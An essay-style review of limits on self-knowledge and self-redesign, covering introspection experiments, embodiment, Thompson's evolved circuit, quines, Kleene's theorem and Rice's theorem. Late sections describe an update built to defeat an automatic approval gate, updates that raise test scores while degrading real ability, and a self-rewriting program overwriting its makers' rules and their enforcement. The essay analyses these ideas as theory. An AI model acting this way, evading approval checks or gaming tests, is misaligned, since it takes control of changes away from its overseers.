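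People can also fail to notice that they have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them tended to shift towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one, while students in a control group remembered correctly. A mind that loses track of its earlier state like this will find it hard to judge whether a change to itself was an improvement.

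Nisbett and Wilson admit that they designed their experiments around situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

A group in Sweden later found a way to catch the mistake in individual people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers excluded two participants who saw through the trick because of flawed presentations. The rest noticed only 46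 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Adding every switch that they identified or might have identified in later interviews raised the total to no more than 26%.

Those who missed a switch usually explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, so their explanations could not have been about the original choice. Independent raters judged the explanations for switched and unswitched faces equally emotional, detailed and confident. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a switch.

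The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), experimenters switched samples of jam and tea, and participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. People also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if an incorrect movement had led to it.

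Researchers disagree about how much these results reveal about introspection. *Telling More Than We Can Know* is still the main target of criticism. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and settled on the last pair, even if she has no idea why that pair looked best. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and to say how they believed they had chosen. The researchers then inferred the process from the choices and compared it with the reports. Morris says the results challenge the view that people have limited insight into how they decide.

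People may therefore know more about their deliberate comparisons than the older experiments suggest. But a mind that wants to make itself more rational also needs to know what causes its choices, and the stocking experiment still makes it hard to defend introspection as a source of that knowledge. None of those shoppers could have corrected for position by thinking harder about her reasons. But a shopper who has read about the experiment can ask a friend to shuffle the stockings before she looks at them. She then corrects for the bias without ever noticing it in herself, which is a problem for the premise that a mind can correct only what it can see.

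### Whether software escapes

Wolfendale names the three kinds of dependence that count as embodiment. Incarnation is dependence on a substrate, interaction is dependence on exchange with an environment, and immersion is dependence on a practical grasp of that environment. People have all three together, but he thinks they could be separated. For example, an isolated human brain might control an android from a distance.

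Much of the hiddenness that Merleau-Ponty and Leder describe comes from immersion, because a body works best as a means of action when its owner does not have to attend to it. A language model that only reads and writes text has no limbs to overlook, so it avoids this way of missing things, but that does not give it a view of its own weights. Some software minds would not avoid it. Wolfendale argues that a virtual body could be a lived body in the full sense, and that the computations behind it could be as opaque to its owner as the inner workings of our bodies are to us. A mind that reached for a simulated cup might know no more about the code that moves its simulated fingers than a person knows about muscle fibres.

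Interaction does not require a robot body either. In *Glamour muscles* (2023), the robotics researchers Beaulieu and Kriegman see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space such as language. A language model that searches the web interacts with an environment, and what it writes next depends on the results. Even if it knew all its weights, it might be unable to predict its own answer without predicting those results. This limits self-prediction without hiding anything about how the model works. Interaction may even improve self-knowledge, since a mind can learn about itself by acting and watching what happens.

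Wolfendale also objects that many defenders of embodiment show that a feature of the body enables a kind of thought, then infer that the same feature limits it. For instance, people judge the direction of a noise by a shortcut suited to the distance between their ears. It does not follow that all thinking consists of such shortcuts, or that every possible mind would need them.

Wolfendale's main counterexample comes from mathematics. In the late 1950s Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can turn inside out without forming a crease, provided its surface may pass through itself. No real ball can do this, and at the time nobody could picture how it could be done. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a way together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. They were reasoning about the same surface even though they did not all have the same senses to help them imagine it. Wolfendale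 expects that humans, aliens and AIs could collaborate in a similar way.

The example refutes the idea that thought can never go beyond what the thinker's body can do or imagine, though it gives no reason to believe that the mathematicians knew how their own brains did the geometry. It also suggests that a mind might get around the limits of introspection by studying its own mechanism with the same abstract tools it would use for anything else. A sceptic would have to show that this kind of study would fail too, and the fact that people do not feel their spleens is no evidence of that.

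### A circuit that used more than its wiring

All software depends on a physical substrate, whether or not it has a body or an environment. If the substrate's physical details contribute to thinking, a mind could read its whole program and still miss part of how it works. An experiment at the University of Sussex produced an electronic circuit whose operation depended on such details. The circuit was first reported in 1996, and Thompson (1997) describes it in detail in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

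Adrian Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged by loading a string of bits. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each linked to its neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, ideally by giving five volts for one and zero for the other. The task would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, at least 20,000 times faster than one cycle of the higher tone, and many people thought the task was impossible.

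He left the circuit's design to a computer, which generated 50 random strings. It loaded each in turn onto the real chip, played the two tones and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average outputs for them. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by combining and slightly mutating strings from the old generation, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be used. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

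At first no circuit could do the task at all. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though the waveforms looked very strange. By generation 3,500 it seemed perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from occasional spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson analysed the best circuit from generation 5,000.

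Thompson first traced every path by which a cell could influence the output through the chip's wiring, which ruled out about half the cells and wires. He then held cells at fixed values to see how many he could disable without affecting performance. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, but some of these 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing the value that one of them computed made the circuit much worse, even though no other cell received that value. Thompson thought such cells probably affected their immediate neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

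The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the final generation onto another part of the same chip, the circuit that had been best scored about 7% worse. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after another 100 generations the circuits were perfect again.

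A mind that ran on circuits like this one could read every bit of its configuration and still lack an essential part of the explanation of how it works. The optimists' premise that a digital mind can read and copy its own state would fail, because the state that matters would include physical properties that no file records. Outside engineers would face the same difficulty. Thompson notes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it.

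Engineers normally avoid this problem by restricting what components may do. Thompson describes the method as breaking a system into parts that people can understand separately, limiting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. In a digital computer, gates treat a voltage as either 0 or 1 and a clock sets when they change, so small differences between chips normally don't affect the result. A language model's weights can therefore move from one machine to another and work much as before, apart from the rounding differences described earlier.

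But these restrictions apply to the hardware, and training can organise the weights in almost any way that improves the score, much as Thompson's algorithm could organise the cells. Thompson's circuit was hard to understand because it exploited the physics of the chip and because nothing in the search favoured a legible design. Only the second reason applies to an ordinary language model, which would be just as opaque on any chip because its opacity comes from how engineers train it.

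### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the term "mortal computation" for computing in which knowledge cannot be separated from the particular hardware that learned it. He contrasts it with ordinary digital computing, where knowledge is immortal because another machine can run the same weights if one breaks. This requires transistors to use enough power to behave identically every time. Hinton suggests giving up this portability to save energy. An analogue circuit can do a neural network's multiplication and addition directly. If the inputs are voltages and the weights are conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a component, each current is the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add up.

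Analogue components of this kind vary from one to the next. Suppose the earlier network, with one weight that learns to triple its input, runs on a chip whose component delivers only 90% of the value that the training algorithm sets. Nobody needs to know about the shortfall, because training raises the setting until the output is right, at about 3.33 (0.9 × 3.33 ≈ 3). If an engineer copies that setting to another chip, whose component delivers 110%, the effective weight is about 3.67, and an input of 2 gives about 7.3 instead of 6.

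An engineer could measure one component's deviation and correct for it, but measuring billions of components that affect one another could be harder than training the second chip from scratch. Hinton therefore expects mortal computers to pass on knowledge by teaching, as people do. A trained system answers many questions, and a new one learns to give similar answers using its own hardware. The pupil may end up with quite different settings, so even a complete list of the teacher's settings would not describe how the pupil works.

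A mortal mind would be at a disadvantage in redesigning itself because it could not read its whole state from a file or try out a change on an exact copy, and it might be unable to restore the earlier version if a change went badly. Human brains have all of these problems, because experience alters physical connections between cells that are not exactly alike in any two people. A language model on ordinary chips avoids them, which supports Omohundro and Sotala on one point, that digital minds would have better access to their own state than people have.

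### Whether only living things can act

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger draws a much stronger conclusion from the separation of software and hardware. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that only living organisms can be agents, meaning systems that set and pursue their own goals. If he is right, no program will ever redesign itself in pursuit of its own goals, however well it understands itself.

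Jaeger's argument starts from the way a cell makes itself. A cell produces proteins and membranes, which maintain the conditions it needs to produce more. Jaeger calls this autopoiesis, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell that stops doing it dies, so continuing to exist is a goal that comes from the cell's own organisation. An algorithm has no such goal. People supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on, and they can erase it and reload it later without affecting its performance.

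Jaeger uses "embodiment" to mean that organisms have no division between software and hardware. A cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them, but those enzymes work only once they have folded into the right shape, which depends on physical conditions that the whole cell maintains. A computer, by contrast, runs an algorithm in near isolation from physics. Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and most problems have no exact definition, while an algorithm deals only with data and rules that are already well defined.

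One reply is that self-manufacture may not be exclusive to living matter. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate it, but doubts that a simulation could capture everything an organism can do. He relies partly on mathematical arguments that go back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, but Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that Rosen's central proof was wrong. Jaeger also accepts that new materials and a different kind of computer might one day produce artificial agents, though he thinks such agents are more likely to come from a biological laboratory.

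Beaulieu and Kriegman agree with much of Jaeger's diagnosis but don't limit embodiment to flesh. They count a system as embodied if it continually takes part in designing and maintaining its own body, so having a body that moves is not enough. A phone can warn its owner that the battery is low, but it doesn't qualify, because a day without power does it no lasting harm. Walking robots mostly don't qualify either, because people design and repair them. A program that cannot move might qualify more easily than a robot under the right conditions. Beaulieu and Kriegman cite an early example of a machine that developed an ability of its own. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied energy to the ones whose output changed usefully in response to sound. The threads became sensitive to vibration although nobody had designed a sensor. Pask still decided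 which responses to reward, so the experiment falls short of a system with its own goals.

One could also accept Jaeger's definition but question its importance. Omohundro's argument applies to any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, wherever the goal came from. A laboratory could give a program the goal of building a successor that scores higher on a fixed set of tests. Jaeger would not count the program as an agent, but the task would be well defined, and he grants that algorithms can outperform people at such tasks. His argument is stronger against a machine that would choose its own direction of improvement, which would mean revising the criterion used to evaluate improvements.

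Jaeger's argument also gives little support to the claim that machine minds must be opaque. He thinks living beings always have a partial view, whereas nothing in an algorithm's small world is hidden from it. This is an overstatement, because a language model's weights are part of its small world, yet the model does not represent them just because they determine its output. Still, Jaeger locates the hidden mechanism in organisms and counts its absence from programs as one reason they are not agents. A sceptic who accepts this cannot easily also argue that having a body would blind every machine mind to its own workings.

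### Which kinds of embodiment make a mind opaque

The case for opacity is strongest when embodiment means dependence on particular hardware whose physical details affect how the mind works, as in brains, mortal computers and Thompson's chip. Such a mind cannot get a complete description of itself by reading a stored program. People are also opaque to themselves because they rely on a felt, practical grasp of the world. A machine that acted fluently through a real or simulated body could be opaque for the same reason, but a designer could give it access to the computations behind its movements. Running on a chip and exchanging information with an environment do not by themselves make a mind opaque, since a simple program that records and explains its every step does both.

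Where having a body does make a mind opaque to itself, it limits introspection more than redesign. A short-sighted person cannot work out the shape of her cornea from her blurred view of the street, but an optician can measure it and a surgeon can reshape it with a laser. If she is an eye surgeon herself, she may understand the whole procedure and choose it for that reason, even though she learned about eyes by studying other people's.

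## What logic and computation rule out

Arguments from logic and the theory of computation would apply to any mind, whereas the evidence about brains and bodies applies only to minds built a certain way. The most popular argument is that no mind can contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the mind, so it would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever.

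Around 1900 the American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this regress with a perfect map of England drawn on English soil. The map must show everything in England, including itself, so it contains a smaller map, which contains a still smaller one, and so on without end, so no surveyor could finish it. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the second map is a thousandth as long as the first and the third a millionth. The argument holds for drawings of this kind but not for computer programs.

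### A program that prints itself

A program that prints its own complete text is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the programming language Python, the instruction `print('hello')` prints the word "hello". A programmer could print that whole instruction by putting it inside the quotation marks of a longer one, but then the longer one would need printing too. Every program written this way is longer than the text it prints, so this approach leads to the same regress.

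The way out is to store a text once and use it twice. An example in English consists of two sentences:

Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence ends up with exactly these two sentences on the page. The same trick works in Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
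```

The first part gives the name s to the quoted text, a template in which `%r` marks a gap and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output is the same 41 characters as the program.

The template has only a gap where the copy of the program will go. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, because the part would be shorter than the whole. The regress argument is right about copies, but it does not account for descriptions from which a program can rebuild the whole.

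The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes his proof as, in essence, the construction of a self-reproducing program, years before anyone could have run one. In plain words, Kleene's second recursion theorem says that whatever a program can do with a text, some program can do with its own text. A common formal version considers any computable rule f that turns each program into another program. For every such rule there is a program e that behaves exactly as the program f(e) does:

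φₑ = φ₍f(e)₎

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes. Printing is only one use of the theorem. If the quine counts the characters instead of printing them, it becomes

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

and prints 51, its own length. A programmer can write such instructions before the full text of the program exists, so, as *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) remarks, there is no chicken-and-egg paradox.

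### A machine that builds itself

In the late 1940s John von Neumann considered the same problem for physical machines. A machine tool is usually more complicated than what it makes, but living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another as complicated as itself from a supply of loose parts.

His design has three devices and a tape. A constructor builds whatever machine the tape describes. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the other two in the right order. The tape describes all three devices but not itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, the controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor then uses up one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it, so the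 new machine can repeat the cycle.

The machine avoids the regress by using the tape both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. Cells use DNA similarly. The design also allows for evolution. If the tape describes an additional device, the offspring will have it too and will inherit any accidental changes to its description. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller may leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

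### What the description leaves out

A quine, a program that prints its own source code, counters the claim that a mind has no room for a complete description of itself. But as with the microprocessor, reading a complete description is not the same as understanding it. Nothing in the quine explains why the template needs two percent signs or which change would make the program shorter.

A program's code usually stays the same while it runs, but its running state, the contents of its memory, changes at every step. A program that records its entire current state has to store the record in its own memory, which changes the state. It could save a snapshot and examine it later, but the snapshot would then show an earlier state. This is good enough for many purposes. For example, programmers often find the cause of a crash in a file that preserves the memory from the moment of failure.

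A language model's weights are like a program's code. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so a complete description of them can stay accurate. But the activity in the network changes with every word the model processes, so any description the model produced of it would be slightly out of date.

### Whether a process can be aware of itself

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, use a version of the regress to argue that no agent can be perfectly aware of itself. They define awareness of something as observing it and having a predictive model of it. They assume that an agent has limited computing resources and that every process uses at least some fixed amount of them. They also assume that information takes time to travel, that awareness can lag behind a process only by a limited time, and that arrows in a diagram can show which processes are aware of which.

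Brcic and Yampolskiy first prove that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, then of that further awareness, and so on. A process with limited resources cannot produce infinitely many results. They then consider the whole agent. If no process is aware of a particular process, the agent is unaware of it too. If every process has another that is aware of it, Brcic and Yampolskiy treat a connected group of processes as one larger process. Nothing outside the group is aware of it, and by the first step it cannot be aware of itself.

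The first step assumes that each level of awareness needs a separate result. Kleene's theorem shows that a single finite description can cover a whole program, including the part that does the describing, so awareness of code does not lead to an infinite series. The series is more plausible for awareness of the running state, since a process that logged each of its steps would have to log the logging. But the program could summarise, for instance by noting that it logs every step. Such a summary meets Brcic and Yampolskiy's requirement that an aware process's model be simpler than the thing it models.

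The step to the whole agent is weaker. If an agent consists of two processes that monitor each other, every process in it is observed. The proof reaches its conclusion only by counting the pair as a third process, which nothing observes. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such circles of awareness can exist, and their table lists the theorem's proof as a sketch.

If the theorem were sound, it would limit only the agent itself, and only while the processes were running or shortly afterwards. An engineer could examine the overlooked process, and the agent could examine it later from a recording. The theorem would also give no reason to think that the overlooked process mattered for improving the agent.

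### Announcing one's own next choice

A more secure limit concerns self-prediction. Suppose a predictor has to announce whether a program will choose tea or coffee, and the program takes the announcement as input and picks the other drink. Either announcement would be false, so no predictor can announce the choice correctly, however powerful it is.

A diagonal argument is a proof that constructs a case that disagrees with every candidate answer. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies it to agents that predict themselves. If a program could always work out its own next choice, a programmer could add a line that made it choose the opposite, and the prediction would be wrong. So no program can always predict its own next choice correctly if that choice may depend on the prediction.

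The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a calculating machine that obeyed deterministic laws could not predict all its own future states. The physicist Donald MacKay made a related argument about people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He imagined a scientist who could predict a man's decision from the state of his brain. If the man believed the prediction, his brain would be in a different state from the one the scientist used. The scientist might be able to adjust the prediction so that it would come true if the man believed it, but it might then be false if he did not, so he would not be making a mistake by rejecting it.

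A predictor can face this limit even with a complete understanding of the program. An engineer who has read the tea-and-coffee program knows what it will do after either announcement, and she can be right every time if she seals her prediction of both the announcement and the choice in an envelope. The limit applies to anyone who announces a prediction, inside or outside the system. A mind runs into it more easily because the process that makes its choices already has access to its predictions, but the mind could also keep a forecast in a file that this process does not read.

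A prediction can sometimes be correct even when announcing it changes the outcome. Suppose the predictor announces a probability p of tea, and the program then picks tea with probability 1 − p. Announcing 80% makes the true probability 20%, but announcing 50% is correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used the same idea to argue that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. This works if the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. If the program instead picks tea whenever the announced probability is below 50%, and coffee otherwise, every announcement is wrong.

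Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, even if the prediction is never announced. Suppose a program H could make these predictions. One could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist. As *Physical unknowables* puts it, the general prediction problem is unsolvable for any deterministic system capable of universal computation, meaning one that can run any program.

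Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this result to deciders, his word for anything that answers yes or no to a question. No method can predict, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach an answer and what it will be. This limit applies to outside engineers as much as to the decider itself. It doesn't rule out predicting most deciders most of the time, and programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop.

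Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an observer with enough time and memory could find out whether it ever repeats a state, which would mean it is stuck in a loop. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so this method is generally impractical.

### Running ahead of oneself

A mind could try to predict its next choice by simulating itself step by step. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program can simulate its own code for any fixed number of steps. The number of steps must be limited because simulating a program that never stops would never stop either. Zhang and colleagues follow the mathematician Nigel Cutland in calling this kind of self-simulation "introspection", though the program only runs a copy of itself.

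The simulation cannot get ahead of the program that runs it. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and usually many. If it takes ten, then after 1,000 real steps the program has simulated at most its own first 100. In those 100 steps, the simulated program has simulated at most its first ten. Popper compared the problem to that of Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he lives.

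Predicting a result sometimes takes fewer steps than producing it. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes about a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in a few. Similarly, a person who always orders coffee can predict her next order without imagining herself in the café. These examples don't show whether a general method could always find such a shortcut.

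Lloyd adapts a 1965 theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that any general method for predicting deciders' answers must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. He gives every decider a time limit T, which depends on the length of the problem, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. The answers form a table with a row for each decider and a column for each question. A contrary decider gives the opposite of decider 1's answer to question 1, the opposite of decider 2's answer to question 2, and so on. If some method could find any entry within the time limit, the contrary decider could also answer in time, and it would have its own row, say row 7. Its answer to question 7 would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no method can always find the entry in time.

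Lloyd's proof supports the claim that every general method for predicting decisions must, for some decisions, take at least as many steps as the decider. It does not support Lloyd's stronger conclusion that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. Because the limit applies to steps rather than time, an engineer with a much faster computer could run a copy of a mind and know its decision before the mind did.

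The limit therefore applies to outside engineers too, but it constrains them less because they can use more hardware. A mind that could rent the same computer would be in the same position. The theorem also applies to improvement: without a shortcut, finding out how a changed version behaves takes at least as much computing as running it, which engineers already do when they test a new model.

### Judging an arbitrary rewrite

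A mind that rewrites itself needs to know whether each rewrite is better. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that rules out a fully general test. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others do not, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. Adding every pair of numbers correctly is one such property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains fewer than 1,000 characters, which is easy to check.

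No procedure can determine, for every possible rewrite of a mind, whether it is an improvement. For any program P, a mind that answers every sum incorrectly could be rewritten to run P first and then answer every sum correctly. This rewrite is an improvement only if P stops, because otherwise the mind never answers anything. A procedure that could assess every rewrite could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

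*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version closer to how AI developers work. It considers a gate, an automatic check that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed update. The old program scores 0, and an update is an improvement if it scores 1. The paper uses Kleene's theorem to construct an update that runs the gate on the update's own text, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts an update that is not an improvement or rejects one that is.

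Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes close to restating Rice's theorem, but they extend it to two tasks that seem easier. No method can search a list of proposals and return an improvement whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. It is also impossible to judge updates with random coin flips and be wrong at most a third of the time.

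These proofs limit outside engineers as much as the mind itself, but they only rule out guarantees that cover every case. A gate can avoid every bad update if it may also reject some good ones. It could do this by rejecting everything, but a useful gate might accept only updates for which it has a proof or that belong to a type it can check. Engineers can also settle for a narrower question by using a test that runs for a fixed time on a fixed list of tasks. Moser and colleagues show that if there are finitely many proposals, trying them all will find any that scores better on such a test.

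The difficulty then lies in the test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering the true score. For example, a model tested only on sums of up to 20 digits could score higher each round while getting worse at longer ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can improve on finite tests but cannot certify, with limited resources, that it or a successor is generally capable on tasks it has not seen.

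### Whether an explanation must be bigger than its object

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that the brain can never fully explain itself. He thought of explaining as a kind of classifying, and held that any apparatus that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects. For example, an apparatus that distinguishes objects by ten yes-or-no properties needs a different response for each of 1,024 combinations, plus the machinery to produce those responses. To explain itself in full detail, the brain would therefore have to be more complex than itself.

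The claim is plausible for an apparatus that must hold a separate response for every possible state of its object at once, but it does not hold for explanation in general. The quine shows that a complete description of a program need not be more complex than the program, and a small computer with enough time and storage can simulate a larger one by working through it piece by piece. A short rule can also explain a large object, as the formula for adding whole numbers does.

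Hayek distinguished explaining the principles by which something works from explaining it in every detail, and he thought the brain could do the first for itself. Understanding the principles is often enough for redesign. An engineer can make an engine more efficient by understanding combustion, without tracking each molecule of fuel. If Hayek were right that a mind cannot explain itself in every detail, the same limit would apply to any engineer no more complex than that mind, but not to a larger machine or perhaps a large team.

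The physicist Thomas Breuer reached a more exact result in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). He considered a measuring device that is part of the system it measures. Suppose the system is three on-off switches and the device is two of them. The system has eight possible states but the device has only four, so at least two states of the system must leave the device in the same state, and the device cannot tell them apart. Breuer showed that the argument holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

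The result assumes that the system has more possible states than the device, and it concerns the exact state of the whole at one time. A program can still describe its own code, because a quine need not distinguish every possible state of the computer. Breuer's argument does not apply to an outside device, which can have a separate switch for each of the three. Measuring the mind's parts one after another would also be enough for many repairs, if the relevant parts did not change in the meantime.

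*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about prediction. A system's model of itself groups together many slightly different physical states. These may develop differently, so the system cannot use the model to predict which future will follow. This matters for a brain or for Thompson's evolved circuit, but a program on an ordinary digital chip can usually ignore such differences and still predict its own next steps.

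The physicist David Wolpert generalised the problem in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). His "inference devices" include any physical system that answers questions, whether by measuring, calculating, remembering or predicting. For every such device there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot reliably answer correctly. One example is "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer makes itself wrong, since the correct answer is yes only if the device says no. The proof holds regardless of the laws of physics or how powerful the device is.

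Another device might be able to answer that question, but there would be some other question it could not answer. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that Wolpert also derived limits on how far a device can control itself and how far two devices can control each other. The theorems therefore apply to outside engineers too, though the questions each engineer cannot answer may differ. They rule out a device that can answer every question, but they give no reason to expect that the unanswerable questions will be the ones an engineer needs to ask when improving a program.

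### An agent smaller than its world

A mind that plans to redesign itself must also predict how the new version will fare in the world. The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, assumes that the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. It considers every computable environment and weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore does not consider environments that contain another AIXI, and that theorems about how well it learns do not apply in them.

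*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts a real agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can be larger than anything in it. A real agent is part of its world and made of the same material. Because it is smaller than the world, it cannot hold a model of every detail, and the true description of the world may not be among the hypotheses it can consider. It must also reason about actions that change itself, which the player never has to do.

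Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, treated an agent's code as part of the environment, which can read and overwrite that code. They also proposed "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits their time and memory. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed agents that learn a model of themselves, partly to judge whether more computing power would help them.

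Kleene's theorem allows a program to describe all its own code, but the program is smaller than the world, so it cannot also describe everything outside itself. This limit is not specific to self-knowledge, because outside engineers are smaller than the world too. Neither they nor the machine can predict every consequence of a redesign exactly, but both can still make improvements, as people always have, with simplified models that are wrong in many details.

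### Whether complete self-modification needs a self-description

Zhang and colleagues claim that a complete self-description is necessary and sufficient for unlimited self-modification. Their July 2026 preprint describes a program made up of a body, which carries out all the operations, and a description, from which the body can rebuild the program's full text. The program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result with a stored evaluator, and passes the evaluation to a stored modifier. The modifier produces the text of a successor, which then runs in the program's place.

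Their completeness theorem states that such a program can reach any program text in a finite number of steps, and that every version before the last can still modify itself. The proof uses a modifier that tries every possible text in a region of spare storage, shortest first, and an evaluator that accepts everything. When the desired text appears, a final modifier installs it. The program can replace its working core along the way by storing a new core as data, transferring control to it, and then overwriting the old one.

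However, Zhang and colleagues define each step as the work of the evaluator and modifier that the program already has, while the proof substitutes different ones. Suppose a program's stored modifier always returns the program unchanged. This program fits their definition but never reaches any other text. The proof shows that someone who can choose the modifiers can reach any text, but not that every such program can do so alone. Trying texts in order would also be hopeless in practice, because there are about 10³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 bits, and a language model's weights take up billions of bits.

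The second theorem shows that the self-description is necessary. It assumes that the system is finite, that nobody supplies it with its own code, and that it can compute and carry out any change to any region of its code while leaving the rest alone. Zhang and colleagues consider the case in which the system changes nothing. Its successor is then identical to it, so the system must be able to produce all of its own code. Since it cannot contain a literal copy of itself, it must contain a description of its code and something that expands that description into the full code.

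This follows only if the system writes out each successor from beginning to end. A program can instead change one number in memory and leave the rest where it is, just as a person can correct a misprint on one page of a book without being able to recite the others. A system that can edit itself in place needs no self-description to stay as it is. To change something, it would still need to find out what to change, but it could read the relevant part when it got there.

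The assumption that nobody supplies the code is also strong. An ordinary operating system lets a program open the file containing its own code, and a laboratory could give a language model access to its weights. Zhang and colleagues would not count the resulting modification as autonomous, because the system depends on outside support. But the choice of system boundary determines whether that support is outside, and if the system includes the operating system or the laboratory, the support is part of what modifies itself.

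Both theorems concern what a system can do to itself, so neither limits an outside engineer, who can replace the code whatever it contains. They also do not show that ordinary improvement requires a complete self-description, because the necessity theorem covers only systems that can make every possible change. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that a system needs the architecture they describe to keep modifying itself recursively. Another of their theorems restates Rice's result for successors, and others link their program to the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

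Zhang and colleagues argue that a program able to rewrite all of its own text can rewrite any rule its makers put there, along with the part that enforces the rule. Such a program may never do so, as the one with the unchanging modifier shows. But they argue that to guarantee it won't, the makers must keep the enforcement somewhere the program cannot write, such as in separate hardware or with people who approve each change.

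## What language models can report about their own workings

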